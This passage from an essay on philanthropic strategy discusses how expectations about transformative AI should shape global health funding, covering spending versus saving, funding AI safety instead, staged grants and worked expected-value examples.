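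Coefficient Giving's two reasons are closely connected, which makes the plan riskier than either reason suggests by itself. The future funding depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic could have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. If AI stalls, much of that money may never appear, while poor people will need as much help as before. Funders who had spent early would then be short of money in the scenario where it is most needed.

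In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving accepts that the money may not come, but considers it just as likely that far more will arrive than expected. It prefers to act on today's information and correct course later. That seems reasonable for a single surge in giving, but repeating it every year would be harder to defend without some savings invested outside AI.

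Others think large donors should do the reverse. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue that AGI isn't a deadline for giving. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors could then hire AI workers to spend the money well. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' AI holdings will grow just as fast, so anyone who waits will have a small share of a much larger pool. It recommends that a large donor give 30–50% of their budget before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% it attributes to MacAskill.

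For global health, the disagreement depends on how much good a dollar could still do after AI arrives. If investments grow tenfold, saving is better than spending now if a dollar spent later would do more than a tenth as much good as one spent today. It probably wouldn't if AI brings widely shared abundance, because the cheapest ways to save a life would already have been funded or become unnecessary. If change is slow or unequal, a later dollar could easily do that much good. One person who replied to ScienceMon feared that AI would leave billions of people without work or savings, and they would certainly need help.

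### Why not fund AI work instead?

Jackson Wagner, commenting on Cook's post, wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to believe that AI will soon transform the world and respond by funding quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence the transformation.

The objection is strong for a donor with a free choice. If bednets save a life for $4,000, then $1 billion spent on AI safety would do as much good as $1 billion spent on bednets by lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, counting only people alive today. Anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks money can reduce it at all will find a reduction that small easy to believe. Jeff Kaufman's family acted on this kind of reasoning. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the couple had given half their income since 2014 and drew on savings to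 give 81% in 2025, because they saw a critical window for preventing an AI disaster.

But many funders can't choose freely between causes. Cook pointed to the large sums already earmarked for global health and animal welfare. The manager of a global health fund can't move it into AI safety, however short their timelines, but can choose between bed nets and deworming. Coefficient Giving has to choose both between causes and within them. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion this year to AI safety, security and the people working on them, and its global health team still has its own budget to allocate.

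Others doubt that their money would help. The forum user aaboyles came to expect an AI catastrophe within years but thought AI safety projects had little chance of success and almost no room for small donations (*aaboyles's Shortform*). ScienceMon, a biologist, had neither the technical skills nor the policy convictions to contribute. Shorter timelines don't settle these disagreements about tractability, because an earlier date makes the work more urgent but also leaves less time for a new project to achieve anything.

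The discount matters even to funders who don't think AI is imminent. Wagner assumed that most global health funders consider transformative AI too unlikely this century to affect their calculations, but another commenter, Thomas Kwa, doubted this, and Cook agreed with him. With a median arrival time of 40 years, a deworming-type benefit has to look 1.6 times as good as a fast one to match it, if AI would end the deworming-type benefit completely. A funder with that timeline who doubts that AI safety work is tractable can still have good reason to adjust their health portfolio.

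Wagner later said the criticism was aimed at huge foundations, not individuals, and proposed looking for causes between the two extremes. One example was lobbying for faster clinical trials and quick delivery of AI-designed medicines to poor countries. These would help people in the near term and might matter even more if AI advances quickly.

### Grants in stages

Forecasts may improve, so a funder might prefer to wait for better ones. Suppose the fast health programme produces 1 unit of benefit per dollar before the AI discount and a slow programme with deworming's schedule produces 3. Suppose also that AI's arrival would end all benefits at once and that the funder thinks the short and long curves are equally likely.

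| Choice today | If the short curve is right | If the long curve is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Slow programme | 0.18 | 1.88 | 1.03 |
| Half on each | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.96 |

If the funder has to choose today, the slow programme is slightly better. If waiting two years would reveal which curve is right, the funder could then pick the better programme. The expected benefit would be 1.22, even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives during the wait and makes the money useless.

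Waiting is worth much less if the only news is that AI hasn't arrived, because that news doesn't change the decision. The short curve's probability falls from 50% to 44%, the slow programme remains the better choice, and the expected benefit drops to 0.98. A 5% return on the money would reverse that loss, but the gain would come from investing, not from better forecasts.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found something similar for spending on AI risk. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong timeline could gain roughly 20–40% by switching to the right one. Changing the probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, so a health funder probably doesn't need to revise its portfolio after every quarterly forecast.

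Funding a programme in stages lets a funder learn without leaving all the money idle. Coefficient Giving's Launchpad Funds, which support new or growing funds for neglected health problems, offer up to 24 months of funding to develop an idea and up to 36 months to begin operating at scale. Mousa, the programme officer behind Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI and global health, expects grants to last two years by default, with renewal depending on the project. Both programmes have other reasons for these limits, but the limits also let the funder check new AI forecasts before committing more money.

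Funding in stages works best when each stage is useful by itself. A round of deworming helps the children who receive it even if there is never another round, but a partly built tax authority may help nobody. Short grants also make it harder to hire good staff. For an institution that takes ten years to build, the funder might do better to commit enough money for a working first version and decide later only whether to expand it.

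A funder can also decide in advance what would trigger a review. For a slow programme with a threefold advantage and no lag, the trigger could be the median of a chosen forecast falling below 15 years. One month of alarming AI news is then less likely to end a programme that still passes the test.

Fast programmes need less of this protection. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. On the short curve, there is only a 43% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then. But a mosquito net lasts about two years, so GiveWell can reconsider before each new campaign.

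### If AI comes late

In the staged example, abandoning the slow programme loses 0.91 units of benefit per dollar if the long curve is right, while funding it loses 0.64 if the short curve is right. Abandoning slow programmes is therefore the worse error here, even though early AI eliminates a larger share of their value.

The calculation leaves out the cost of starting again. Coefficient Giving stresses that organisations need time to hire people, make plans and expand into new regions. If funders close a programme that trains civil servants because AI seems five years away, they can't recover the lost decade of training by reopening it in 2036. Keeping a small version running, with its staff and its relationships with governments, may be worthwhile if that costs much less than rebuilding it.

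Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good a strategy would do in it. The paper concerns work on AI, but the same principle strengthens the case for slow health programmes. Someone certain of the short curve should fund deworming over the fast programme only if deworming looks at least 13.8 times as good before the discount. If they give the short curve a 90% probability and the long curve 10%, the threshold falls to 7.2 times.
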